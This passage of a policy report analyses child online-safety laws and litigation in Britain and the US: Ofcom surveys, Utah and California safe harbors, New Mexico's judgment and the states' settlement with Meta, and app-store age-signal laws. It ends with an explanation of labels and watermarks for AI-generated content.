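| At least one kind of harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
| At least one of the most harmful kinds, such as pornography or content promoting suicide | 30% | 31% |
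| Content that they found inappropriate and that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats the first two rows as essentially unchanged and suggests that the fall in the last row may reflect a reduction in the most egregious material. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (October 2026) extended the comparison to nine months after the duties began. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom again found no significant change in exposure and called this "concerning". *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026), a news agency story, also reported that Ofcom found the new measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm from social media.

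Like the studies of filters, these surveys could miss a real improvement, because they count a child as exposed after a single harmful post. They also have no comparison group, so exposure might have risen without the codes. But a large reduction would probably have shown up in at least one of the first two rows, particularly the second, because the Act aims to keep children from seeing that material at all.

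Part of the explanation may be that age checks on pornography sites do not address most of the problem. Children most often reported seeing harmful content in their personal feeds (35 percent, compared with 37 percent before the duties). Among those who had seen the most harmful kinds, the share naming TikTok as a source rose from 35 to 42 percent, while the shares naming YouTube and Facebook each fell by 7 percentage points.

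User reports have not made up for this. Of the children surveyed, 87 percent knew about reporting tools and 86 percent called them easy to use, but only 12 percent had reported the harmful content they saw. Among those who had, the share who were told the service would investigate rose from 13 to 27 percent. *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*, an analysis of Ofcom's data by the Lisbon Council, a think tank, found that removals declined over the same period. Companies can acknowledge a report much more easily than they can make a good decision about it.

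The unchanged exposure could mean the recommended measures are too weak, or that large platforms have not properly implemented them. Ofcom can fine a platform that has not implemented the measures or an adequate substitute. If a platform has implemented them all and children still see the material, Ofcom can only change the code and wait for Parliament's approval. STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’* reported in May 2026 that Ofcom had asked Meta, TikTok and YouTube for more detail on how they detect harmful content and keep it from children. Ofcom promised to take enforcement action against any that were not using appropriate systems.

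## Teen safety settings on Instagram and its rivals

Under the British codes, a platform that takes the listed measures is safe from the regulator but can still lose a family's lawsuit. Lawmakers in Utah and California wanted to protect platforms from such lawsuits. Families or public prosecutors could sue over harm to teenagers, but a platform would have a defense if it had imposed certain limits or regularly checked its own features.

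Utah's HB 464, passed in 2024, allows lawsuits against social media companies over mental health problems that a minor develops from excessive use of a service whose algorithm chooses what users see. The company has an affirmative defense if it limits the minor to three hours a day across all devices, blocks access between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., gets a parent's consent to the account, and disables features that prolong use, such as autoplay. A company that does all four can defeat the claim even if the minor developed mental health problems from using the service.

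These conditions are much harder to meet than an obligation to offer a settings menu, because the company has to impose the limits itself. Instagram's own settings would not have qualified. In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, protections that Instagram automatically applies to users under 18. Instagram sends teenagers a notification to leave after an hour on the app and mutes their notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., but they can keep scrolling in both cases.

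The same month, a federal judge blocked a companion Utah statute, SB 194, which required platforms to check users' ages and apply protective settings. The injunction did not cover the right to sue under HB 464.

California's AB 2408 (2022) would have let public prosecutors seek penalties of up to $250,000 per violation from large platforms whose design addicted children. A platform could have avoided liability by auditing its features at least quarterly and correcting any that the audit found risky within a set period. The bill failed in the state Senate's appropriations committee. SB 680 revived the idea in 2023, added harms such as eating disorders, and kept an audit defense. It stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee.

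The audit defense was a management rule, in Coglianese and Lazer's terms. Its weakness was that a company had to fix only what its audit found, so a thorough audit would have cost more than a lax one and earned the same protection. Utah's time limits are cruder, but a court can check them with a test account.

### Trials without a safe harbor

Meta had no safe harbor for offering safety tools in the trials of 2026, so it could cite them only as evidence for juries and judges to weigh with the other evidence. According to Claims Journal (2026), a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman after finding that Meta and Google had harmed her by making their products addictive. TikTok and Snap had settled with her shortly before the trial.

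The New Mexico trial produced a long written decision, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In the first phase, the jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6, 2026 that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares.

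Some of Biedscheid's findings concern harm that user tools do little to prevent. In an internal test in June 2019, Meta found that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that "People You May Know", which suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80 percent of the adult–minor connections that broke Meta's rules. A time limit or a reporting button would not have stopped Instagram from introducing these people to each other. Both figures predate Teen Accounts, but Biedscheid still thought that recommended connections between adults and adolescents caused the most significant harm of this kind.

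Meta also presented evidence that adolescents often get around its age checks and other safety tools. This helped explain why harm continued, but it also showed that Meta knew how easily teenagers evaded the tools. Biedscheid noted that Meta still expressed surprise when teenagers used its AI chatbots in unintended ways, though he considered such use entirely predictable.

Meta claimed immunity under Section 230(c)(1). Biedscheid rejected the defense because the state's claim concerned the platforms' design, not what users posted on them.

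An expert for the state estimated that 21 percent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts said that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid found the state's analysis more thorough. But that analysis relied heavily on a 2023 survey and could adjust only for the differences between children that the survey recorded. If unhappy teenagers turn to social media for reasons the survey missed, the estimate is too high. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms.

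### Two audits of safety features

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports tests of Instagram's individual safety features. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, ran the first round in March 2025. He and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy ran the second in June and July. They tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's own list of safety announcements, leaving out four that did not mainly concern safety and two for methodological reasons.

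The researchers set up test accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent, and a stranger or bully trying to reach the teenager. The teen accounts kept Instagram's default settings, as they would if a parent had just handed over a new phone. For each feature, the researchers wrote down when it should activate and what it should do, then acted out that situation on an iPhone and recorded the screen. They ran these tests when the accounts were new and again two weeks later.

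For example, Meta said that adults could not message teenagers who did not follow them. In March 2025 the researchers sent such a message from an adult's account, and it arrived. Meta appears to have fixed this later, but Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they did not know, and those adults could then message them. To test the protections against bullying, the researchers sent an abusive message from one teen account to another. Instagram delivered it without any warning.

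| Rating | What it meant | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with a serious limitation, such as being off by default | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as described, and users did not have to find it and switch it on | 8 (17%) |

Nine of the red features never activated during the tests and seemed to have been discontinued. "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling, is on Meta's list but no longer exists. A law that rewarded a company for launching a tool could therefore keep protecting the company after the tool was discontinued, unless someone checked.

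Fairplay is an advocacy group, and the report calls for the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal law that would make platforms responsible for harmful design. Two bereaved parents who campaign on the issue wrote the foreword, and Béjar later testified in the New Mexico trial. Cybersecurity for Democracy doesn't endorse legislation and took no part in writing the section that recommends it. The individual findings are fairly easy to check against the screen recordings, but the ratings involve more judgment. For example, a filter that a determined teenager can get around in two minutes is rated red even if it protects teenagers who never try to.

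Meta objected that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how its tools work. It also said that teenagers placed in the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The audit did not measure how often teenagers come to harm, so its results cannot refute that claim. It also did not weight the features by importance. Only 5 of the 24 features concerning unwanted contact and bullying earned a green rating, but one reliable block on strangers' messages could prevent more harm than several minor features. Meta could settle much of the disagreement by publishing data on harm before and after it introduced the protections.

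A second audit, *Broken, Buried, or Missing* (2026), covered 86 features on four platforms and rated 51 (59 percent) as failing. Advocacy groups also took part in this one, so it shares some of the first audit's weaknesses. But the similar failure rate suggests Instagram's tools are not unusually bad.

### Optional tools and defaults

Few people used Instagram's optional tools. According to court evidence, uptake of the "Take a Break" reminder was about 1.8 percent at one point. The parties disputed that figure, but even at ten times that rate, more than four in five users would have gone without the reminder. Parental supervision, which lets a parent see and limit a teenager's use, had somewhat higher uptake. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had it enabled at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of their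 parents had changed any settings.

Reporting tools did worst. Fairplay cites Meta's estimates that fewer than 1 percent of users who have a harmful experience report it, and that only 2 percent of those who report it get help. By these estimates, fewer than 2 in every 10,000 users who have a harmful experience get help by reporting it.

Meta said in April 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions of Teen Accounts. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure partly reflects that requirement and not just teenagers' willingness to keep the restrictions. It also leaves out teenagers of that age who told Instagram they were adults.

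The Los Angeles jury also heard about Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta carried out with the University of Chicago. According to press coverage of the trial, the survey found no association between how closely parents supervised their children and how attentive the teenagers were to their own social media use, whether the parents or the teenagers described the supervision.

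Supervision may still help despite this result. Parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, which would hide the benefit. The survey also asked about supervision in general, not Instagram's parental controls specifically. Still, the result raises doubts about any law that would protect a company because it gives parents a way to supervise.

### Uptake and efficacy in the model

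The model from the first section shows how much the default matters. It again assumes that 1,000 harmful incidents would occur in a year, that the settings could address 60 percent of them, and that dropped precautions would add 100. The table below uses an uptake of 1.8 percent for an optional tool and 97 percent for a default. Neither audit measured efficacy, so the table assumes either 50 percent, as in the first section, or 17 percent, the share of features that passed the Fairplay audit. The 17 percent only stands in for a weak set of tools, because the share of features that work is not the same as the share of harm they prevent.

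| | Efficacy 17% | Efficacy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tool, 1.8% uptake | 2 prevented, net −98 | 5 prevented, net −95 |
| Default setting, 97% uptake | 99 prevented, net −1 | 291 prevented, net +191 |

Even if the optional tool worked perfectly, it would prevent only about 11 incidents, so improving it would hardly help. The default setting breaks even at about 17 percent efficacy, so its value depends almost entirely on whether it works.

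The table probably makes the default look better than it is, because it assumes that the teenagers who come to harm have the setting on as often as other teenagers do. If a quarter of the incidents happened to teenagers registered as adults, effective uptake would fall to about 73 percent, and the setting would need an efficacy of about 23 percent to break even.

The 100 incidents from dropped precautions are also hypothetical. Meta had no immunity for offering these tools, so it had no legal reason to stop at them. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the New Mexico case. The timing suggests that the threat of liability helped, although new legislation and bad publicity also put pressure on Meta.

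### The New Mexico order

Biedscheid's order, which covers Facebook and Instagram users in New Mexico, relies mainly on prohibitions and default settings. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to it, and must prevent such adults from messaging minors. It must keep minors' Instagram accounts private and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to change the setting. With a few exceptions, Meta must stop push notifications to minors overnight and during school hours.

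The order also caps minors' use at 90 hours a month across the two platforms and has no provision for parents to lift the cap. The cap averages three hours a day, the same as Utah's limit, but a teenager could use it up in ten days at nine hours a day. It would still affect the heaviest users. According to Meta's data, the 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month.

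Another provision bars Meta for five years from removing or weakening its minimum protections for adolescents without the state's written agreement or a court order. A tool-based safe harbor could include the same condition, so that a company would lose the safe harbor if it cut back on its existing safety measures.

Only one term sets a target for a measured safety result. Meta must report its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material and improve that rate by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. If Meta detected 60 of every 100 new images at the start, a 5 percent improvement could mean detecting 63. The target is modest and hard to verify, since nobody can easily count the images Meta misses. Meta also supplies the baseline itself.

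The state also asked for changes to the recommendation algorithms, but Biedscheid refused because they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll either, although he found that they contribute to compulsive use. Restricting them at one company could unfairly harm it while its competitors remained unrestricted, and the features are closely tied to how platforms present content.

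The court felt unable to order changes to these features, so the judge instead ordered Meta to tell users about their risks and the available tools. New users under 18 will see an information screen every day for their first 30 days, and all minors will see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week. Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability, but it limited the remedies the court could order.

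Biedscheid also refused to appoint a child safety monitor because he thought the state's proposed standards were too vague and the monitor would have ended up deciding what level of harm was acceptable. Meta will instead file a public report on its compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if Meta breaks a term. His reasoning resembles Ofcom's argument for specific measures, but violating the order can lead to further penalties, and following it does not protect Meta from other lawsuits.

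Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment. With the jury's penalty, the judgment totals $942 million. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends.

### The settlement with the states

On August 18, 2026, a trial began in Oakland, California, in a case state attorneys general had brought against Meta over the same platforms. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing.

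Reports of Meta's settlement total range from $17 billion to $18 billion, mostly because some include Texas. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main agreement provides up to $17.1 billion and covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas separately announced a settlement of more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida did not join.

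Meta may never pay the full settlement of about $18 billion. Kuntz (2026), in *An Update on the Harms of Social Media on Teen Mental Health*, reports that about $12.7 billion is guaranteed over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions, including a one-hour daily limit, and each paying about $5.3 billion as well. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general called the deal "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

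Most of the restrictions are defaults. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one, and both become stricter if other platforms agree to similar terms. The following table compares the restrictions with Utah's defense and the New Mexico order.

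| | Time limit for minors | Overnight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 464 defense | 3 hours a day | No access from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. |
| New Mexico order | 90 hours a month | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Settlement now | 2 hours a day | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Settlement if rivals join | 1 hour a day | No access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Other terms are bans, including one on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Some are optional tools, such as a non-personalized feed and a switch to turn off autoplay. Few people used "Take a Break", so these optional tools will probably matter much less than the time limits, unless parents use their power to require the autoplay setting.

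Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. The result being measured is speed, which a platform could achieve by quickly rejecting most reports, so the auditor would also need to examine the decisions. None of the listed terms requires Meta to reduce the number of teenagers who come to harm.

The settlement provides more outside scrutiny than the New Mexico order. An independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information will report to the attorneys general for five years. Meta also plans to share data with an independent research foundation, which could help show whether the restrictions reduce harm.

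The conditional terms address Biedscheid's concern that teenagers can move to another app when one platform becomes stricter. But YouTube and TikTok would each have to pay about $5.3 billion and limit their own teenage users, so they have little reason to join unless they expect to lose in court. Meta would pay more if they joined, but they would then be under the same restrictions as Meta.

James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed Meta's settlement to the evidence emerging at trial and to pending legislation in California. He called it proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also quotes people who doubt that it will bring meaningful change.

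It is too early to know who is right. The judge in Oakland approved the agreement the day the parties announced it, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months, until about the end of February 2027, to make the product changes. The deal leaves in place thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta therefore still has a legal reason to do more than the settlement requires.

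### Finding the teenagers

As in Britain, a default for minors protects only those the platform recognizes as minors. The settlement requires Meta to improve its methods for detecting users under 18 and removing those under 13. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to check their age. Children that young also rarely have identification or a credit history.

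He therefore adopted Meta's own proposals, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must ask for proof of age when its software predicts that a user is under 13, and mark the account for deletion if the user doesn't provide it within 30 days. If Meta believes that someone is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat them as a minor. Phone companies or app stores might be able to supply more reliable age information, but they were not parties to the case, and the court had no power over them.

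## Age signals from phones and app stores in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, in October 2025. From January 1, 2027, it will require operating system providers, such as Apple and Google, to ask for the age of a phone or computer's main user and pass an age range to apps. The New Mexico court had no power to demand this kind of age information. Compliance is mandatory, but the Act includes a safe harbor for companies that supply a working interface in good faith, even if many of the ages people enter are false.

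### From the setup screen to the app

Under the Act's current text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the setup screen must require the "account holder", defined as an adult or the parent of a minor user, to enter the main user's birth date, age or both. The operating system then converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. A mother setting up a phone for her 12-year-old daughter would enter the girl's birth date or age, and the system would place the girl in the under-13 bracket.

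When the daughter downloads and launches a video app, its developer must request her age bracket, which the Act calls a signal, from the operating system provider or the app store. The request goes through a programming interface, which lets one program get data from another. The developer receives the bracket but not her birth date, and neither company may share the signal for purposes the Act does not require.

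Once the developer has the signal, the law treats it as having "actual knowledge" of the girl's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. This matters because some laws apply only to companies that know a user's age. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the state's consumer privacy law as an example. A business that knows a child is under 13 needs a parent's consent to sell her personal information, and if she is between 13 and 15, she must consent herself. A free game can avoid this rule by never asking its players' ages, but not once it receives the signal.

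The developer must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that points to a different age. A streaming service might have such information because a parent set up a child's profile on the family account. The service must then go by the profile.

Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027 to offer the age screen on devices set up before the Act takes effect. Developers must request age signals by the same date for apps already on those devices, but only if they have updated the app since the start of 2026.

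### The legal bargain

A company that violates the Act faces a court order and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $7,500 for each intentional one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. A provider that negligently failed to show the age screen on 100,000 children's phones could owe $250 million.

An operating system provider or app store is not liable for an erroneous signal, or for anything a developer does after receiving a signal, if the provider or store makes a good-faith effort to comply, given available technology and reasonable technical limits or outages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, called this protection a "broad safe harbor".

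The protection for erroneous signals could defeat both kinds of lawsuit that a safety tool can provoke. An adult whose phone reports him as a child has a claim over the tool itself if he loses access to an app. The parents of a 12-year-old whose phone reports her as an adult have a claim over harm the tool failed to prevent if a dating app admits her and someone she meets there harms her.

It is less certain that the protection covers lawsuits under other laws, such as a negligence suit by those parents, and no court has decided the question. The phone's maker could point out that the sentence granting the protection does not limit it to claims under the Act. The parents could reply that the sentence is in the section on the Attorney General's penalties, and that the Act describes its protections as additional to those of other laws.

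Developers at first got less protection than operating system providers. An early draft presumed that a developer who relied on the signal in good faith had complied with any state law requiring age verification, unless credible evidence showed that the user's age was different. The legislature dropped that presumption. The version it passed in 2025, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), gave developers the burden of actual knowledge but did not protect them if the signal was wrong. AB 1856 added that protection in 2026, in nearly the same words that protect operating system providers.

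No agency tests the interface or samples the signals for accuracy. According to the Assembly's analysis, the state Department of Justice would probably need at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if it hired staff to enforce the law, and would need no money if it did not enforce it.

### How AB 1856 changed the Act

Newsom asked for changes when he signed the original bill, because streaming services and game companies had told him it did not fit family accounts shared across several devices. AB 1856, which he signed on September 10, 2026, ties the signal to a device's primary user and lets age information from a parent's account settings override it. It also makes app stores explicitly responsible for fetching and relaying the signal, and forbids companies to prompt users to change their age. Companies may not request a signal unless a law requires them to.

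The amended Act does not cover operating systems whose licenses let people copy, modify and redistribute them, which includes open-source systems. It also does not cover operating systems with no account setup feature.

In April, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) set out amendments to the bill under which browsers would have relayed the age signal to websites legally required to verify age. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the state was extending the system before anyone had tested it. The legislature removed the browser provisions, so a pornography site with no app in an app store will receive no signal.

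### Three links in the chain

The Act reduces harm to a child only if someone enters her true age, the app gets the signal, and the app then treats her differently. The companies' liability is heaviest for the second step, getting the signal to the app.

| What has to happen | Who must do it | Who is answerable if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a true age | The parent or child at the setup screen | Nobody, if the operating system provider acted in good faith |
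| The app gets the signal | Operating system provider, app store and developer | Each of them, to the Attorney General |
| The app treats the child differently | Developer | The developer, to the Attorney General, but only where another law requires different treatment |

The Act does not require anyone to check the age entered, or penalize a parent or child for entering a false one. Its definition of an account holder assumes that an adult sets up the phone. That definition does not cover a 12-year-old who sets up her brother's old phone alone, and the setup screen cannot detect that she is doing so.

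Few figures exist on how often children would lie at this point. The Senate committee quoted France's data protection regulator, which reported that 23 percent of minors in the UK say they can get around blocking measures. That figure measures confidence rather than behavior. It may also overstate the problem here, because the regulator cited it while discussing VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country but do not change the age stored in a phone. Ofcom's finding that 45 percent of British children aged 8 to 12 use TikTok is more worrying. Most of them had probably given a false age or used someone else's account, which suggests that simply asking for an age stops few children who want to get in.

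Asking for a user's age once, at device setup, could work better than asking in each app. A parent is more likely to be present then than when a child opens an app, and many parents will give the right age. But some will enter a false one so their child can use an app that friends use. The Senate committee's analysis repeated an assurance that users cannot change the signal later, but the Act as passed has no rule against changing it.

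Asking for a user's age only once also makes a wrong answer worse. Today, a child who lies about her age to one app misleads only that app. If her phone reports her as an adult, every app that requests the signal must treat it as the main indicator of her age. California's 2024 law on addictive feeds requires platforms to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor. A platform that received an adult signal for a 12-year-old could cite that signal to justify showing her the feed.

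Some platforms have software that predicts age from behavior, which might catch the error. The Act does not specify whether such a prediction counts as "clear and convincing" information. If it does, a platform with good software takes on duties that a platform without any avoids, much as a video host that pays people to watch uploads takes on duties under copyright law. If it does not, the platform may keep treating the girl as an adult. Either way, the Act gives companies no reason to build the software, though Meta must improve its own detection under its settlement with the states.

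The second link has fewer gaps. One is that the Act creates no liability when the person using the device is not the user described by the age signal, such as a younger sister who borrows the phone.

At the third link, the Act requires a developer only to use the signal to comply with whatever law applies. A developer that doesn't can face penalties under the Act in addition to any under the other law. The Senate committee noted approvingly that the Act requires no restrictions, content moderation or design changes. If no other law requires a game to stop strangers from messaging children, the game can receive a signal that a player is 11 and change nothing. The federal children's privacy law and California's privacy law already apply here, but both mainly concern data.

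Much of the age signal's effect therefore depends on other laws, some of which courts may block. KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* (2026) reports that from January 1 platforms in California are also supposed to stop tailoring feeds to keep users under 16 scrolling. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November to block the state's ban on addictive social media features for children. If the companies win, phones will still report that a user is 14, but apps will have fewer legal duties to act on that information.

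The signal makes a difference only if every step works, so the success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of children's phones hold the right age, 90 percent of apps request it, and half of those apps then change anything that matters. The signal would make a difference in about 32 percent of cases. Getting every age right would raise this to 45 percent, while a court ruling that cut that half to 10 percent would lower it to about 6 percent. Even 32 percent may be too high, because the children who enter false ages are probably the ones who most want to use risky apps.

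Apple and Google will hold data that could test the first link. They could compare the number of phones reporting each age bracket with the number of children who own a phone, which surveys can estimate. A large shortfall in the brackets for children would show how many children's phones had been set up with an adult's age. The Act does not require the companies to publish those counts.

### Reasons for the design and objections to it

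Supporters mostly defend the Act by comparing it with the alternatives. Asking for a birth date in every app takes little effort, but users can easily lie. Checking identity documents works better, but users would have to send them to dozens of companies, any of which could leak them, and many teenagers don't have any. The Assembly privacy committee adds that software that estimates age needs a great deal of data and is least accurate near the legal age limits. Under the Act, one company holds the birth date and the others receive only an age bracket.

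The second attraction is certainty. Platforms have long said they have no definitive way of knowing who is a child, and the signal removes that excuse. It also gives honest developers one answer to rely on. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reports that Google and Meta supported the bill. Meta's support makes sense because the Act moves the job of asking users' ages from its apps to the phone.

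The third reason is constitutional. In 2025 a federal judge blocked much of an earlier California law that required businesses either to estimate children's ages or to give every user a child's protections. The Senate committee thought AB 1043 was much safer from constitutional challenge because it restricts nothing. A parental consent requirement for users under 16 was more open to challenge, and AB 1043's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, agreed to remove it. The third link is weak partly by design, to make courts less likely to strike down the law.

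The digital rights group EFF (2026) still considers the Act unconstitutional. It accepts that the Act doesn't require age verification but expects fines of up to $7,500 per child to push companies into it, leading to more ID checks and face scans. The safe harbor weakens this argument, because a company that isn't liable for wrong ages has little reason to pay for checking them. But the protection depends on a good-faith effort that takes "available technology" into account. If a court decided that good faith required cheap, accurate face scans, EFF would be right. If the court read the phrase only as excusing companies for what technology can't yet do, EFF's fear would be overstated, though ages would still go unchecked. EFF also says the Act makes companies block young people from lawful speech, but nothing in the text requires this. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after the legislature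 exempted open-source systems and left out browsers.

The Motion Picture Association wanted developers to be able to tell app stores to block downloads by minors, instead of collecting age data about children they do not want as customers. The privacy committee saw some appeal in this for adult-only apps but rejected the idea, because any developer could then shut minors out to avoid the law's burdens, and families would lose the choice.

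### Parental consent in Texas and Utah

Texas and Utah went further than California in checking ages and involving parents. Texas's SB 2420 requires app stores to verify every user's age by "commercially reasonable" methods and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something inside one. A false birth date entered without a parent's supervision should therefore work less often than in California, and a parent can refuse an app whatever its developer does. The law also requires developers to rate their apps for four age groups.

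California avoided some drawbacks of requiring parental consent. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the early California draft, arguing that some parents would use the power to cut children off from health information or support. It cited figures showing that only 38 percent of LGBTQ youth live in affirming households, while 60 percent find online spaces supportive.

Texas's good-faith protections mainly concern ratings. An app store may rely in good faith on the information a developer supplies, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it applied "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. A parent who approved an app because of a wrong rating might therefore have no claim under the Act against the app store or the developer.

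Rulings by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the Texas law in December, days before it was due to take effect. Judge Robert Pitman compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let Texas enforce the law during its appeal, first provisionally in late May 2026 and then by a full order on June 4. It treated downloads as commercial transactions, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. It also thought the burden on companies was minimal because the law requires only commercially reasonable checks and accepts industry standards, so the loose terms that make the law easy to satisfy also helped Texas defend it.

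On July 6 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to block Texas's app age verification law. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the trade association behind one of the lawsuits expected an expedited appeal hearing in early August. The Fifth Circuit's June order decided only whether Texas could enforce the law in the meantime, not whether it is constitutional.

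Utah's law, by contrast, has lost most of its enforcement. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) postponed the duties of app stores and developers to May 6, 2027. App stores must then verify ages and get parental consent, as in Texas. They must also block minors from an app if its developer asks, an option California refused the film industry. A developer that followed the act's requirements and relied in good faith on the store's age data and notice of consent is not liable for violating the act. This safe harbor applies only to lawsuits under the act, and app stores have no equivalent.

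App stores may not need a safe harbor under the Utah act. The amendments removed the state attorney general's power to enforce it and left lawsuits to harmed minors and their parents, who can recover at least $1,000 per violation. They can sue over only a few prohibited acts, such as enforcing a contract against a minor without a parent's consent or misusing age data, and not over an app store's failure to verify a child's age.

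The change ended the court challenge. A trade association had sued in February 2026, and its claim targeted only enforcement by the attorney general, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)* reports that the association withdrew the suit on April 21.

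## Labels and watermark detectors for AI-generated content

Labels for AI-generated content work much like California's age signal, which carries a fact about a phone's user from one company to another. A label carries the fact that a machine made an image, video or recording. Someone has to attach that information, it has to survive copying, and someone has to show it to the viewer. California, the European Union and India all have rules on this that took effect in 2026, but only India's make a platform's immunity depend on following them.

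### Three kinds of mark

A visible label is text or an icon that people can see without software, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. Anyone can remove that label by cropping the picture. A label that a platform displays beside a post is not part of the file, so it disappears when someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

Signed provenance metadata is a record of a file's origin, stored in the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When an image generator saves a picture, it records which tool made the picture and when. It then computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the picture changes, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key held by the company that runs the generator. The viewer's software checks the signature with the company's public key and recomputes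 the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the company issued the record and nobody has altered the picture since.

The record is easy to lose. A screenshot makes a new file that contains only what was on the screen, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. TechInformed notes that C2PA makes tampering evident but does not prevent the metadata from being removed. A more durable version adds a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

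A statistical watermark is a pattern spread through the content itself. In a simplified version for images, the generator picks 10,000 small patches and makes each one very slightly brighter or darker according to a secret list. The changes are too small to see, and one patch isn't enough to detect the watermark because patches naturally vary much more than that. The detector uses the list to add up the evidence from all the patches.

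Suppose a watermark changes the brightness of each of 10,000 patches in a picture by 1 unit, and the natural variation has a standard deviation of 20. The changes add up to 10,000, while the natural variation mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of 20 × √10,000, or 2,000. A marked picture therefore scores about 5 standard deviations above zero, which an unmarked picture would reach by chance about once in 3.5 million cases. Cropping away half of the picture lowers the expected score to about 3.5, which an unmarked picture reaches once in 5,000 cases. If heavy compression halves the changes instead, the score falls to 2.5, which an unmarked picture reaches once in 160 cases.

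Whoever runs the detector must choose a threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, a platform that checked a billion real photographs would wrongly flag about 200,000. With a threshold of 5, it would wrongly flag only about 290, but it would miss half of the intact marked pictures and nearly all of the cropped ones. Real systems use neural networks to place and find the pattern and do much better than this, but they face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed marks. Text watermarks work similarly, by making a model slightly favor certain words.

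A good watermark usually remains readable after ordinary copying, but may not after a deliberate attack. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and had another AI model rebuild them. Against one watermark designed to resist tampering, this removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks, while simpler attacks removed at most 3 percent.

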